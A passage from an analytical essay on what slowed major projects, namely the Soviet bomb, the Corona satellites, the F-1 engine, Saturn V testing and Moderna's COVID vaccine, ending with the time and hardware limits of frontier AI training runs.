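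War damage makes the comparison with the United States harder still. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people, and much of its industry was in ruins. Chernyshev says the plutonium complex was built as quickly as the American one, although by the dates given here the first reactor took about nine months longer. Some of that delay must come from the war rather than from anything inherent in making plutonium. Gordin lists the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and competing civilian needs as the factors that slowed the Soviets most.

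Groves had predicted these problems but still got the date badly wrong. In late 1945 he told the Senate that a secret Soviet program would probably need 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had less inside knowledge of the industrial effort, estimated in 1946 that it would take about five years. Gordin explains that Groves had not accounted for how much Stalin could force out of a poor country. A forecaster can therefore correctly identify the slowest step and still greatly overestimate how long it will take, because a determined government can speed up production.

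### Breakout time

Nuclear inspectors and arms-control negotiators also concentrate on material, because large reactors and enrichment plants are much harder to hide than a bomb design, which can fit on a few sheets of paper. Inspectors can also measure what goes in and out of these plants. "Breakout time" is how long a state would need to make enough material for one weapon with the stocks and plants it already has.

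Suppose a weapon takes 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and a state has 10 kg and can make 5 kg a month. Its breakout time, the time it needs to make the rest, is three months. If it also has a large stock of partly enriched uranium to use as feed, the same plants will make highly enriched uranium faster, as Y-12 did once other plants had enriched its feed, and the breakout time will be shorter.

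Breakout time leaves out the work of turning the material into a weapon. The Soviets needed only about two months for that last stage, but their bomb laboratory had been preparing for three years. A state that hadn't prepared would take longer, while one that had prepared in secret might be just as quick. Breakout time also doesn't count plants that inspectors don't know about. It would have been of little use in August 1945, when the Soviet Union had no plants to base a calculation on and the main question was how fast it could build them.

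A state with enough material for one weapon is also far from having an arsenal. Gordin points out that when American forecasters said how soon the Soviets would "have the bomb", they could mean a working reactor, a first test, a sizeable stockpile or a way of delivering the bombs. By Chernyshev's figures, the Soviet Union had 19 kg of plutonium at the end of 1949, enough for about three bombs of the American wartime type. The United States had 235 bombs at the time.

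## Learning by test in the Corona satellites and the F-1 engine

In both bomb programs the longest wait was for material. The programs to build Corona, the first US photo-reconnaissance satellite, and the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V Moon rocket, were testing hardware within about a year of starting, but the hardware kept failing. Engineers had to work out why a test had failed, change something and test again, so the finish date depended on how many cycles they needed and how long each one took.

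### Corona's fourteen launches

President Eisenhower approved Corona on 7 February 1958, according to *CORONA*, a history page from the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency. The CIA and the Air Force ran the program in secret and launched the satellites under the cover name Discoverer. A Thor missile lifted a second rocket stage, the Agena, which carried a camera into orbit. The camera wound its exposed film into a capsule. To return the film, the Agena had to point the capsule the right way and release it. Small rockets then had to spin the capsule to keep it steady, a larger one had to slow it down, and a parachute had to open so that an aircraft could catch it over the Pacific. A failure at any step lost the film and usually kept engineers from learning whether the later steps would have worked.

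| Discoverer | Launch date | Days since previous launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 February 1959 | | No camera or capsule aboard; may not have reached orbit |
| 2 | 13 April 1959 | 44 | No camera; capsule landed on the wrong side of the world after a timing error |
| 3 | 3 June 1959 | 51 | No camera; too little thrust from the Agena, no orbit |
| 4 | 25 June 1959 | 22 | First camera; too little thrust again, no orbit |
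| 5 | 13 August 1959 | 49 | Camera failed on the first orbit; capsule went up instead of down |
| 6 | 19 August 1959 | 6 | Camera stopped by the second orbit; capsule lost |
| 7 | 7 November 1959 | 80 | Capsule did not separate |
| 8 | 20 November 1959 | 13 | Orbit too high; camera failed; capsule lost |
| 9 | 4 February 1960 | 76 | Booster fault, no orbit |
| 10 | 19 February 1960 | 15 | Rocket veered off course; safety officer destroyed it |
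| 11 | 15 April 1960 | 56 | Camera worked; spin rockets exploded, capsule lost |
| 12 | 29 June 1960 | 75 | Instruments instead of a camera; no orbit |
| 13 | 10 August 1960 | 42 | Instruments instead of a camera; Navy recovered the capsule from the sea |
| 14 | 18 August 1960 | 8 | Aircraft caught the capsule, with film, the next day |

The 14 launches span 537 days, so the average gap was

537 days / 13 intervals = 41 days

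This understates the turnaround time, because four pairs of rockets went up only 6 to 15 days apart. Engineers could not have redesigned much between the two launches of a pair. If each pair counts as one round of testing, there were ten rounds, and a new one began every 59 days on average.

The major changes came in the long gaps between flights. Engineers improved the booster after the June 1959 failures. The two August failures grounded the program, and the team discovered that the re-entry system was getting colder than its design allowed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*. The next two flights had more camera and system trouble, which led to further changes. The cameras failed partly because the film's acetate base became brittle and broke in a vacuum. Discoverer 9 carried a new polyester-based film. After Discoverer 11, engineers replaced the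 spin rockets with cold-gas jets and left the camera off the next two flights to make room for instruments to monitor the capsule.

Better analysis could probably have prevented some of these failures. Someone checking the commands could have caught the timing error on Discoverer 2. The cold and the brittle film were predictable in principle, and tests in a chamber that reproduced the conditions of orbit could have revealed both. But the engineers would have needed to know which conditions to reproduce, and in early 1959 they had few measurements from orbit. The shortage of thrust is a borderline case, since engineers can calculate how much a rocket should lift but have to fly it to check the calculation.

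The faults that ended Discoverers 9, 10 and 12 were different. A rocket has thousands of parts that can fail, and in 1960 the main way to find the weak ones was to fly many rockets. These failures also delayed the testing of everything else. The polyester film was ready by 4 February 1960, but two boosters failed in a row, so nobody knew whether the film worked in orbit until Discoverer 11 flew 71 days later.

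The first launch came almost 13 months after Eisenhower's approval, so a complete first design on day one could have saved at most 13 months, and probably far less, since workers would still have had to build and prepare the rockets. A design that already included the later fixes might have saved another year. Discoverer 5, the first flight to put a camera in orbit, flew 371 days before Discoverer 14. If its camera and capsule had worked, the United States would have had its film in August 1959. This estimate assumes the most that better thinking could have achieved, and the fixes look easier to foresee in hindsight than they were.

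### Combustion instability in the F-1

The F-1 burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, as many earlier engines had, and NASA told its designers to stay within past experience. A senior manager at Rocketdyne, which built it, called it "a big dumb engine". But it produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust, far more than any earlier American engine, and according to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023) its troubles came mainly from its size.

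The worst trouble was in the injector, a metal plate about a metre across that sprayed fuel through 3,700 holes and oxygen through 2,600. A slight ripple in the chamber pressure made the spray burn unevenly, which could strengthen the ripple into a pressure wave that circled the chamber about 500 times a second. Oefelein and Yang (1993) compiled the test records in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*. In three early designs, the pressure swings reached 65%, 150% and 400% of the average chamber pressure. Once started, a wave continued until the test crew cut off the propellants.

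Rocketdyne ran 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960, and 20 of them became unstable without any outside disturbance. It then tried designs based on the injector of the smaller H-1 engine, and these failed too. On 28 June 1962 instability destroyed a complete engine, and two more were lost by the end of January 1963. Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's crewed spaceflight office, asked whether it was time to start work on a backup. The engineers persuaded him that this would take effort away from fixing the F-1.

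Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the Saturn rockets, said in November 1962 that ten years of research had not produced rules for designing a stable injector. Engineers therefore had to work almost entirely by trial and error, and a solution for one engine usually did not work for another.

Trial and error is especially hard here because an unstable engine can run normally many times before something sets it off. An engine that becomes unstable by itself in 1% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs in a row without trouble, and a rocket with five such engines would have about a 5% chance of an unstable engine on every launch. Proving an engine safe by waiting for instability to appear would have taken hundreds of tests for each design.

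The engineers instead triggered the instability themselves. They mounted a small explosive charge in the side of the combustion chamber, started the engine, and set the charge off within about a second of full thrust. The standard charge held only 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram, but it briefly raised the chamber pressure to about double its normal level. Instruments then recorded the damping time, which is how long the engine took to settle. NASA credits the method with an immense saving in time and cost, because every run now tested the engine's stability. The team could also compare two designs after a handful of runs, because they could measure damping times instead of waiting to see whether a rare instability occurred.

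An all-out effort called Project First ran from October 1962 to September 1966, when NASA approved the engine for crewed flight. The usual figure of 2,000 full-scale tests covers only this project, which averaged about 43 tests a month. Oefelein and Yang put the total for the whole development at about 3,200. Project First tried 14 injector patterns and 15 arrangements of baffles, the metal walls that divide the injector's face into compartments. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* also gives 2,000 tests and counts 210 injector designs, though it gives the effort's length as two years.

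Over 90% of the tests went into improving one family of injectors, and the design changed in steps:

- **Baffles.** In the pattern the team chose, 13 compartments reduced the pressure swings from 150% to 65% of the average. The baffles did not cure the problem alone, but no injector without them ever became reliably stable.
- **Wider fuel holes.** Widening the holes from 4.2 to 5.8 millimetres made the fuel enter more slowly and form larger drops, which burned farther from the injector. An engine that had never recovered from a bomb now did so in 183 milliseconds on average, though single runs ranged from 10 to 530. NASA froze this version for the engine's preliminary tests in June 1963.
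- **A different angle for the fuel jets.** The fuel now met slightly downstream of the point where the oxygen jets met. With still slower fuel, the average recovery time fell to 27 milliseconds.
- **Tilted oxygen jets.** Turning the jets beside the baffles away from the metal cut the recovery time in one series from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13.

NASA approved an injector for the F-1 for flight in January 1965, and by November the engine had completed its stability demonstrations. It had to regain stability within 45 milliseconds.

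Many of these steps had to happen in order because one fix exposed the next problem. The wider fuel holes caused a new kind of pressure surge, which the team traced mainly to fuel sprayed along the chamber wall as a coolant. Reducing that fuel from 10.9% to 4.6% of the flow mostly eliminated the surges. Changes to the oxygen jets then produced a weak, steady oscillation that the engineers called "buzz" and never completely eliminated. More test stands would have let them try more variants at once, but nobody could have studied the buzz before building the injectors that produced it.

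Research at Princeton did shorten the search. It had shown that burning too close to the injector helped sustain the waves, which gave the engineers a reason to try larger drops. But a Rocketdyne executive admitted in 1967 that the causes were "still not completely understood". Even so, 65 F-1s flew on 13 Saturn Vs from 1967 to 1973 without any combustion instability, according to NASA.

It is less clear how much time a stable injector in 1959 would have saved the Moon program. It would have spared engineers several years of work on the engine, but other parts of the rocket were also late or unfinished. A first stage with five F-1s fired on a test stand in April 1965, two months ahead of schedule, but the first Saturn V did not fly until November 1967, more than a year after the engine had qualified for crews. By then the F-1 was no longer holding up the program, though it may well have been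 on the critical path in the winter of 1962–63, when Holmes feared for the landing date.

### All-up testing

The bomb tests shortened each comparison between designs. For the complete Saturn V, NASA saved time by removing whole flights from the schedule.

The Saturn V had three stages, and in 1963 NASA planned to add working stages one at a time. The first launch, in March 1966, would have a working first stage under two dummies. The second, in July, would have two working stages. A flight with all three would follow, and then one with the Apollo spacecraft on top.

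George Mueller took over crewed spaceflight from Holmes in September 1963 and concluded that the existing test plan would take too long and cost too much. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), he ordered that the first Saturn V fly with every stage working and a complete spacecraft. Engineers called this "all-up" testing. Mueller had brought the idea from Air Force missile work, where the Titan II program had already used it.

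Most senior engineers at von Braun's centre opposed it. They had developed their earlier rockets step by step and had seen many of them fail. One objected that nobody could assign a probability of success to a stage that had never flown. The second stage worried them most, because its cluster of five engines burned liquid hydrogen.

But a rocket with water in its dummy upper stages would have been much shorter than the real one, with a different shape and different vibrations, because liquid hydrogen takes up much more room than water of the same weight. Filling full-sized dummy tanks with hydrogen would have solved this, but then there was little reason not to burn the hydrogen, as Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* recounts. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, later pointed out that crews would also have had to rebuild parts of the launch site for each version.

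All-up testing can make sense even though a rocket with three live stages is more likely to fail than one with a single live stage. If each stage has a 90% chance of working, the whole rocket has only a 73% chance. But the second stage can't be tested in flight unless the first one works. If the first stage of an all-up rocket fails, engineers learn about as much about that stage as they would have with dummies on top, though they lose expensive upper stages and may find the cause harder to trace. If the first stage works, they test the second on the same flight. The drawback is that the first launch has to wait for the slowest stage to be ready. Mueller scheduled that launch for January 1967, ten months later than the old plan, although tight budgets probably explain part of the delay.

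Estimates of the time saved differ because they assume different alternatives. NASA describes the old approach as taking four flights and 12 extra months, which matches three additional flights at the planned four-month intervals. Mueller also wanted the rocket to be ready for a crew on its third flight if the first two succeeded, while the official schedule allowed for a crew on the seventh. His timetable put the third and seventh flights nine months apart.

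Von Braun's later estimate was much larger. He thought that without all-up testing NASA would have flown at least ten Saturn Vs without a crew, and nobody could have landed on the Moon as early as 1969. NASA made two such flights. Eight more would have taken 16 to 24 months at the two or three months between launches in Mueller's schedule, which would have moved the landing from July 1969 to between late 1970 and mid-1971. *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* (2015) reports a 1963 estimate of late 1971. A saving of about a year seems well supported, and two years is plausible if NASA would have been as cautious as von Braun thought.

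The first all-up flight, Apollo 4, succeeded on 9 November 1967. The second, Apollo 6, had serious engine problems on 4 April 1968. NASA had planned a third uncrewed flight, but on 27 April its administrator, James Webb, approved putting astronauts on that flight instead, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. Mueller's memorandum had asked for two successful flights before a crewed one, and it is hard to count Apollo 6 as one. The engineers believed they understood what had gone wrong, and in October they tested one repair, a redesigned fuel line for the upper-stage engine's igniter, on Apollo 7, which used the smaller Saturn IB. Two months later the third Saturn V took three men around the Moon. NASA had avoided at least one more uncrewed flight by relying on an explanation of the failure that no Saturn V flight had yet confirmed.

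Corona shows how all-up testing can go badly. From June 1959 most of its flights carried the complete system, and three of the eight cameras launched before Discoverer 14 never reached orbit because their rockets failed. The approach suited the Saturn V better because years of ground tests had made each stage likely to work.

### Why physical tests are slow

Firing the engine took very little of the time. Oefelein and Yang count 703 engine tests of the F-1's final design, with a total running time of 61,564 seconds, or about 17 hours. The average test ran for 88 seconds. Almost all the turnaround time went into building and installing hardware, preparing the stand, and interpreting the measurements.

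Flight tests also used up their hardware. An aircraft can fly for hundreds or thousands of hours before it enters service, but every part of a Saturn V flew only once. Each Corona launch needed a new Thor, a new Agena and usually a new camera. An F-1 on a test stand could fire again unless it was damaged, which helps explain why the engine team could run 43 tests a month while Corona averaged less than one launch a month.

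There were also few places to test. Discoverers 4 to 9 all left from two pads at Vandenberg in California, which probably explains why the launches came in pairs. The F-1 was too powerful for existing facilities, so it needed new stands, including one in the Mojave Desert that was 76 metres high. A single late part could tie up a site for months. The rocket for Apollo 5, the first flight of the lunar module, stood on its pad from April 1967 until January 1968, mostly because the module arrived late and its engines leaked.

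After a failure, engineers often had little to examine. The capsule from Discoverer 5 disappeared in August 1959, and trackers found it only months later, in a higher orbit than the one it had left. The rocket meant to slow it down had fired in the wrong direction. Saturn engineers could not recover most of their hardware either, so they had to decide before launch what to measure. Apollo 5's rocket was equipped to take 1,225 measurements, but engineers could still need another flight to find a fault in a place they hadn't thought to instrument.

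The F-1 team used smaller, cheaper tests throughout to get around these limits, with mixed results. Scaling up the H-1's injector failed because the larger chamber and higher pressure changed how the propellants burned. A low-pressure chamber with transparent walls let engineers film the flames, but it could not reproduce conditions in the F-1, and a version that ran at nearly the right pressure was not ready until June 1963. A metal ring that had cured instability in an earlier, smaller engine also worked in the F-1, where disturbances died out within 20 milliseconds. But it reduced the thrust from each kilogram of propellant by about 10% compared with the final engine, so the team could not use it. Experiments on the H-1 did confirm that large fuel holes helped, and the team then used full-scale firings to find the right size. Researchers who use small AI models to predict the behaviour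 of large ones also risk getting results that do not hold at full scale.

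## COVID-19 vaccines, designed in days and tested for months

Corona and the F-1 went through many failed designs, but Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, mRNA-1273, needed only one. Scientists finished the design two days after the Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence, and the United States authorized the vaccine 340 days later. Most of that time went into testing, much of which was spent waiting for volunteers to fall ill.

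The vaccine contains mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for cells to make a protein, in this case the spike on the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to recognise the spike. Designing the vaccine meant choosing the exact sequence of the mRNA. Moderna, a biotechnology company in Massachusetts, did this with a research centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step | Share of the 342 days |
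|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the sequence | | |
| 13 January | Scientists finish the design | 2 | 0.6% |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first clinical batch | 25 | 7.3% |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 17 | 5.0% |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 21 | 6.1% |
| 27 July | The 30,000-person trial begins | 133 | 38.9% |
| 7 November | Cut-off for the interim count, 95 cases | 103 | 30.1% |
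| 21 November | Cut-off for the final count, 196 cases | 14 | 4.1% |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for authorization | 9 | 2.6% |
| 18 December | The United States authorizes the vaccine | 18 | 5.3% |

The dates up to March come from Moderna's press release *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, and the start date of the large trial comes from NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020). The case counts come from a briefing that the US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), prepared for its outside advisers. NEJM Journal Watch reports that Moderna's vaccine was authorized one week after the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

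Making and checking the first batch took 42 days, 21 times as long as the design. Even that was fast, and such speed can depend on luck. *Critical Path to First-in-Human Batches of ChAdOx Vectors, Including for Emergency Response* describes the same step for a different family of vaccines, whose basic design was also well established before the pandemic. The paper attributes much of the team's speed in 2020 to good fortune. The team's facility happened to have been making a similar product, and losing any of a handful of experienced people could have stopped the work.

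The longest entry in the table, 133 days, covers the small trials that had to come before the large one. The first tried four doses, from 25 to 250 micrograms, on 120 volunteers. A second trial, with 600 volunteers, began on 29 May, according to *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*. In slides on its development plan, Moderna (2020) listed its requirements for starting the large trial: results from the first trial after the second injection, a safety report from the second trial, and animal studies showing that the vaccine protected against the virus and did not make the disease worse.

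These steps were partly serial, since nobody could choose a dose for 30,000 people before seeing how a few dozen had responded. The second injection came four weeks after the first, so the first volunteer could not have shown a full response before late April. The rest of the 133 days is harder to explain from the dates alone. Moderna also had to recruit volunteers, make more vaccine and prepare 99 trial sites, and any of these may have been the slowest step. The company overlapped the trials where it could, and all three were still running in December.

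### Counting to 151 cases

The large trial gave half its volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo. It was event-driven, so the statisticians would compare the two groups after a set number of volunteers had fallen ill, whatever the date. Moderna planned the final comparison at 151 confirmed symptomatic cases of COVID-19, with earlier comparisons at 53 and 106.

The trial counts cases because volunteers who stay healthy provide almost no information about whether a vaccine works. The vaccine had to be clearly more than 30% effective, meaning that it cut the risk of illness by more than 30%. With groups of equal size, about 39 of every 95 cases would occur in the vaccine group if the vaccine were only 30% effective. At the interim analysis, the vaccine group had 5 cases and the placebo group had 90. Each extra look at the data raises the risk of a false success, so the standard of evidence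 was higher for the early looks, but a split of 5 to 90 easily met it.

The wait follows from the formula for events that nobody controls. The FDA gives the rate of illness in the placebo group as 56.5 cases per 1,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for a year or twelve people observed for a month. With 15,000 people on placebo,

15,000 people × 56.5 cases / 1,000 person-years = 848 cases per year, or 2.32 per day

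151 cases / 2.32 cases per day = 65 days

Twice as many volunteers would have halved this to about 33 days. Including the few cases expected in the vaccine group shortens the original figure slightly, to 61 days. A trial of a useless vaccine would also have taken about 33 days, because both groups would have fallen ill at the placebo rate. An event-driven trial therefore takes longer to reach the required number of cases when the vaccine is good, although a very good vaccine can pass at an early analysis.

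But 65 days is probably too long, because the published rate appears to include all the time since the first injection, while cases counted only if they began at least 14 days after the second. At that rate, the 185 placebo cases in the final analysis imply about 3,274 person-years, or 86 days for each person in the placebo group. The typical volunteer was by then only nine weeks past the second injection, so cases could have counted for only seven weeks, or 49 days. If the rate covered only those seven weeks, it would be about 100 per 1,000 person-years, and 151 cases would take 37 days.

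Moderna chose its volunteers partly for their exposure to the virus, which made COVID-19 cases accumulate faster in the trial. About 82% had jobs that put them at risk of infection, and a quarter were health workers.

The epidemic also helped, although infections during the American summer wave came too early to count. The first volunteers received their second injection on about 24 August, and the count could not begin until two weeks later, on about 7 September. There were 113 cases by the interim analysis, 18 of which the committee checking diagnoses had not reviewed in time. The final analysis, two weeks later, included 196.

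Part of that jump came from volunteers who had just entered the counting period, but the risk to each person also rose. Dividing the placebo cases by a rough estimate of the time at risk gives about 80 cases per 1,000 person-years before 7 November and at least 145 in the following two weeks. On 11 November, Moderna (2020) reported a sharp increase in cases over the previous week and expected its first look at the data to include far more than the planned 53 cases.

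### What more volunteers could not shorten

Enrolling more volunteers could not have produced a valid case in the first 42 days of the trial, because each person had to wait 28 days between injections and then 14 more for immunity to build.

Safety monitoring took even longer. In October 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers that it expected a median of at least two months of observation after the last injection, so at least half the volunteers had to be followed for two months. The agency explained that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine usually begin within six weeks. It also wanted some assurance that protection would not fade immediately.

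Suppose every volunteer had received a first injection on 27 July. The safety data would have been ready no earlier than

28 days between injections + 61 days of observation = 89 days

or 24 October. In fact enrolment continued until late October, and the trial met the two-month rule with the data of 21 November, after 117 days. Instant enrolment would therefore have saved about four weeks. Doubling the number of volunteers at the same pace of recruitment would have saved nothing here and might have cost time, because the typical volunteer would have joined later.

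If everyone had enrolled on the first day, with 15,000 people on placebo and the corrected rate, the trial would have reached 151 cases after 42 + 37 = 79 days, ten days before the safety data would have been ready. The actual trial also reached 151 cases before it had enough safety data. If cases arrived steadily between the two cut-offs, the count passed 151 on about 14 November, a week before the safety follow-up was long enough.

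So by the end, the wait for infections, usually described as the slow part of a vaccine trial, could have been a little longer without delaying the trial. Even without the November surge, the count would have finished at about the same time as the follow-up. The count was this fast only because the virus was spreading widely. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines*, a review written while the trials were getting started, warned that if many countries controlled the virus, it could be hard to measure whether any vaccine worked. At a quarter of the corrected rate, 151 cases would have taken about five months, and the count would easily have been the slowest step.

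### Infecting volunteers deliberately

A human challenge trial removes the wait for infections by deliberately exposing every volunteer to the virus. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed this for COVID-19 vaccines in March 2020. Researchers would find a dose of virus that infected most unvaccinated people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to build, expose them all and monitor them in isolation. About 100 people might be enough, compared with the 30,000 in Moderna's trial, because most of the placebo group would become infected within days.

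The proposal would have replaced the part of the large trial that measured efficacy. It kept the early trials and added a separate safety study of at least 3,000 vaccinated people, including the elderly and the chronically ill.

Eyal and colleagues proposed limiting the risk by choosing healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was spreading and might well catch it anyway, and by guaranteeing them medical care. Society already lets people risk their health for others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do, and each week of delay would mean many thousands of deaths. They also argued that if a vaccine made the disease worse, a challenge trial that exposed a few people at a time could reveal this sooner than a field trial and harm far fewer people.

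Critics pointed out that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. *The Emergency Response Capacity of Plant-Based Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* notes that researchers had used challenge trials for cholera, malaria and typhoid. But they had studied diseases such as typhoid for decades and could cure them with antibiotics. In *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, the philosopher Evans (2020) objected to how supporters counted the benefits. He argued that to justify the risk, they needed some reason to expect that a successful trial would get vaccines to people sooner, not just the possibility that it would.

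Results in young volunteers might also not predict how well a vaccine protects older people. Eyal and colleagues accepted that protection in a challenge trial might not carry over to natural infection, and proposed to monitor this after the rollout began. Moderna's final analysis gives some support to the worry about age. Efficacy was 95.6% in adults under 65 and 86.4% in older ones, though the second figure is based on only 33 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 96%. All 30 severe cases were in the placebo group. A trial of 100 healthy young adults could not have shown the vaccine's efficacy in older people or its protection against severe disease.

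Evans's objection looks stronger when applied to Moderna's calendar. If a challenge trial had started on 27 July, it would have needed 42 days for the injections and immunity, and perhaps two weeks of observation. It would have shown by about 21 September that the vaccine worked, almost seven weeks before the interim count. But under the proposal, the 3,000-person safety study would have started only after the challenge trial succeeded. Under the FDA's two-month rule, that study would have taken another 89 days and ended on about 19 December, four weeks after the real trial met the rule.

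Running both studies at once would have brought the date forward by four weeks, to 24 October. But that saving comes from enrolling a small safety study quickly, and a field trial could have saved as much time by enrolling everyone at once. If the regulator had accepted one month of observation, the saving would have been about two months. In March 2020, nobody knew that the field trials would gather cases so fast, and a challenge trial would have been much more useful if infections had fallen.

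Human challenge trials also took time to prepare. Eyal and colleagues thought that the preparations might take several weeks. Britain, the first country to try, infected its first volunteers only in March 2021, almost three months after the US authorization. Accounts differ on how long the preparations took. Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London, whose talk appears in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, says that the government commissioned the work in early 2020. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* presents the study as a response to an October 2020 open letter signed by more than 100 people, including 15 Nobel laureates. Either way, challenge trials could have sped up the first vaccines only if someone had prepared them well in advance.

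### Making doses before the results

The table has no entry for producing the doses for use after authorization, because Moderna made them while the trial was still running. This concurrency carried a risk similar to that of the overlapping weapons programs, because the doses would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed.

Outside money covered part of that risk. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, paid for the first manufacturing of mRNA-1273, and Medical Xpress' *Advisory committee votes to recommend EUA for Moderna vaccine* (2020) reports an advance purchase of 200 million doses. Buying doses early meant that vaccination could begin soon after authorization, without a wait for the first supplies, but it did not make the authorization come any sooner.

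Even so, production became the slowest step once testing was over. On 17 December, six days after the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was authorized, there was not enough of it for everyone who was eligible.

### The research behind a two-day design

By the free-design test, having the design on day one would have saved two days out of 342, the smallest saving of any program described so far. But that figure depends on counting from January 2020, after researchers had already done most of the thinking.

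The spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and a useful vaccine should show the immune system the shape it has before then. *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* describes the two small changes to the protein's sequence that hold it in that shape in Moderna's vaccine. Researchers had developed this technique on earlier coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, so in January 2020 scientists could apply it to the new spike without experimenting on that spike first.

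The mRNA method predates the pandemic by decades; a review of vaccines and drugs, *COVID-19*, dates the first successful use of an mRNA vaccine to 1993, with a protein from the influenza virus. According to Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, by 2019 the company had published early human results for vaccines against two potential pandemic strains of influenza and had encouraging interim results against cytomegalovirus, a common virus. The method suits emergencies because manufacturers can begin as soon as they know a virus's genetic sequence. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains that they make the mRNA by a chemical process, whereas they have to grow many influenza vaccines in chicken eggs.

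Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* recounts that Moderna and the NIH had planned a rehearsal to find out how quickly they could respond to a new virus. The manager of Moderna's earlier Zika vaccine, which had taken ten months, agreed to start the rehearsal as soon as someone posted the new virus's sequence. The team therefore began work on 13 January with a tested method and a plan for using it.

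The earlier research probably saved much more than design time. Without it, Moderna might still have produced a design within weeks, but it might have been weaker, and the company might not have found out until the small trials or even the large one. It would then have had to make a batch of a new vaccine, repeat the small trials and wait again for cases. In 2020, going from a finished design to the interim count took almost ten months, so a single failure at the end could have delayed the vaccine by most of a year. Soviet physicists avoided a similar late failure when Fuchs warned them about the plutonium gun.

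More knowledge might also have shortened the large trial, though regulators would still have wanted the safety follow-up. If researchers had known what level of antibodies protects people from COVID-19, they could have checked for that level in blood samples a few weeks after vaccination, much as the F-1 team measured damping times instead of waiting for a rare instability. But in 2020 nobody knew the level, and the most direct way to find out was to vaccinate thousands of people and see who fell ill.

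## Large training runs and the hardware they need

Once Moderna's large trial was under way, most of the remaining time went into waiting. A frontier-scale training run also means months of waiting, but a laboratory can calculate its length in advance:

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose much of the rest while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilization takes

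5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

That top speed is roughly the H100's, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick for AI hardware. The 40% may be too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for the main training of two Chinese companies' models, partly because it assumes a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At 25%, the same run would take 231 days.

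Bigger clusters have made a given training run much shorter. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3, a 2020 model that took two weeks to train, would take under two hours on Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Yet Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, because laboratories have put both the extra chips and extra months into bigger runs. Gustafson described the same habit among people who got bigger computers in the 1980s.

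### Why more chips help only up to a point

Doubling the chips would cut the 145 days to about 72 if utilization stayed at 40%. Utilization would probably fall, because the adjustments to the parameters still have to happen one after another. If the run makes a million adjustments in 145 days, each takes 12.5 seconds. A laboratory with more chips can either make each adjustment faster or try to manage with fewer adjustments.

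To process each batch faster, a lab can give copies of the model to more groups of chips and have each group process a smaller part of the batch. The groups then have to combine their results before any of them can continue. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter for every batch, however small its part, or about two trillion numbers for a model with a trillion parameters. Doubling the number of copies halves the computing each group does between exchanges, but each group still has to receive the same amount of data. With enough copies, the chips spend more time exchanging results than computing them.

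A laboratory can also split the model itself across chips. But each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before, so a batch has to pass through the layers in order. Each transfer between chips adds a small delay, however fast the arithmetic is. If these delays added up to one second per adjustment, a million adjustments would take at least 11.6 days, no matter how many chips the laboratory used.

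The other option is a larger batch, which gives every chip more to do and should require fewer adjustments to the parameters. This works well at first, because a larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to change them. Beyond a certain size, extra examples add little to the estimate, and doubling the batch no longer halves the number of adjustments.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these limits in a theoretical model, since an experiment would have needed millions of chips. For a three-month run with 2024 technology, they found that utilization begins to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 10³¹ FLOP is impossible. Better connections between chips might raise the limits by a factor of 100 at most. Beyond that, developers would need methods that tolerate much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, and both may be hard to achieve.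 The model leaves out some overheads, so the real limits are probably lower.

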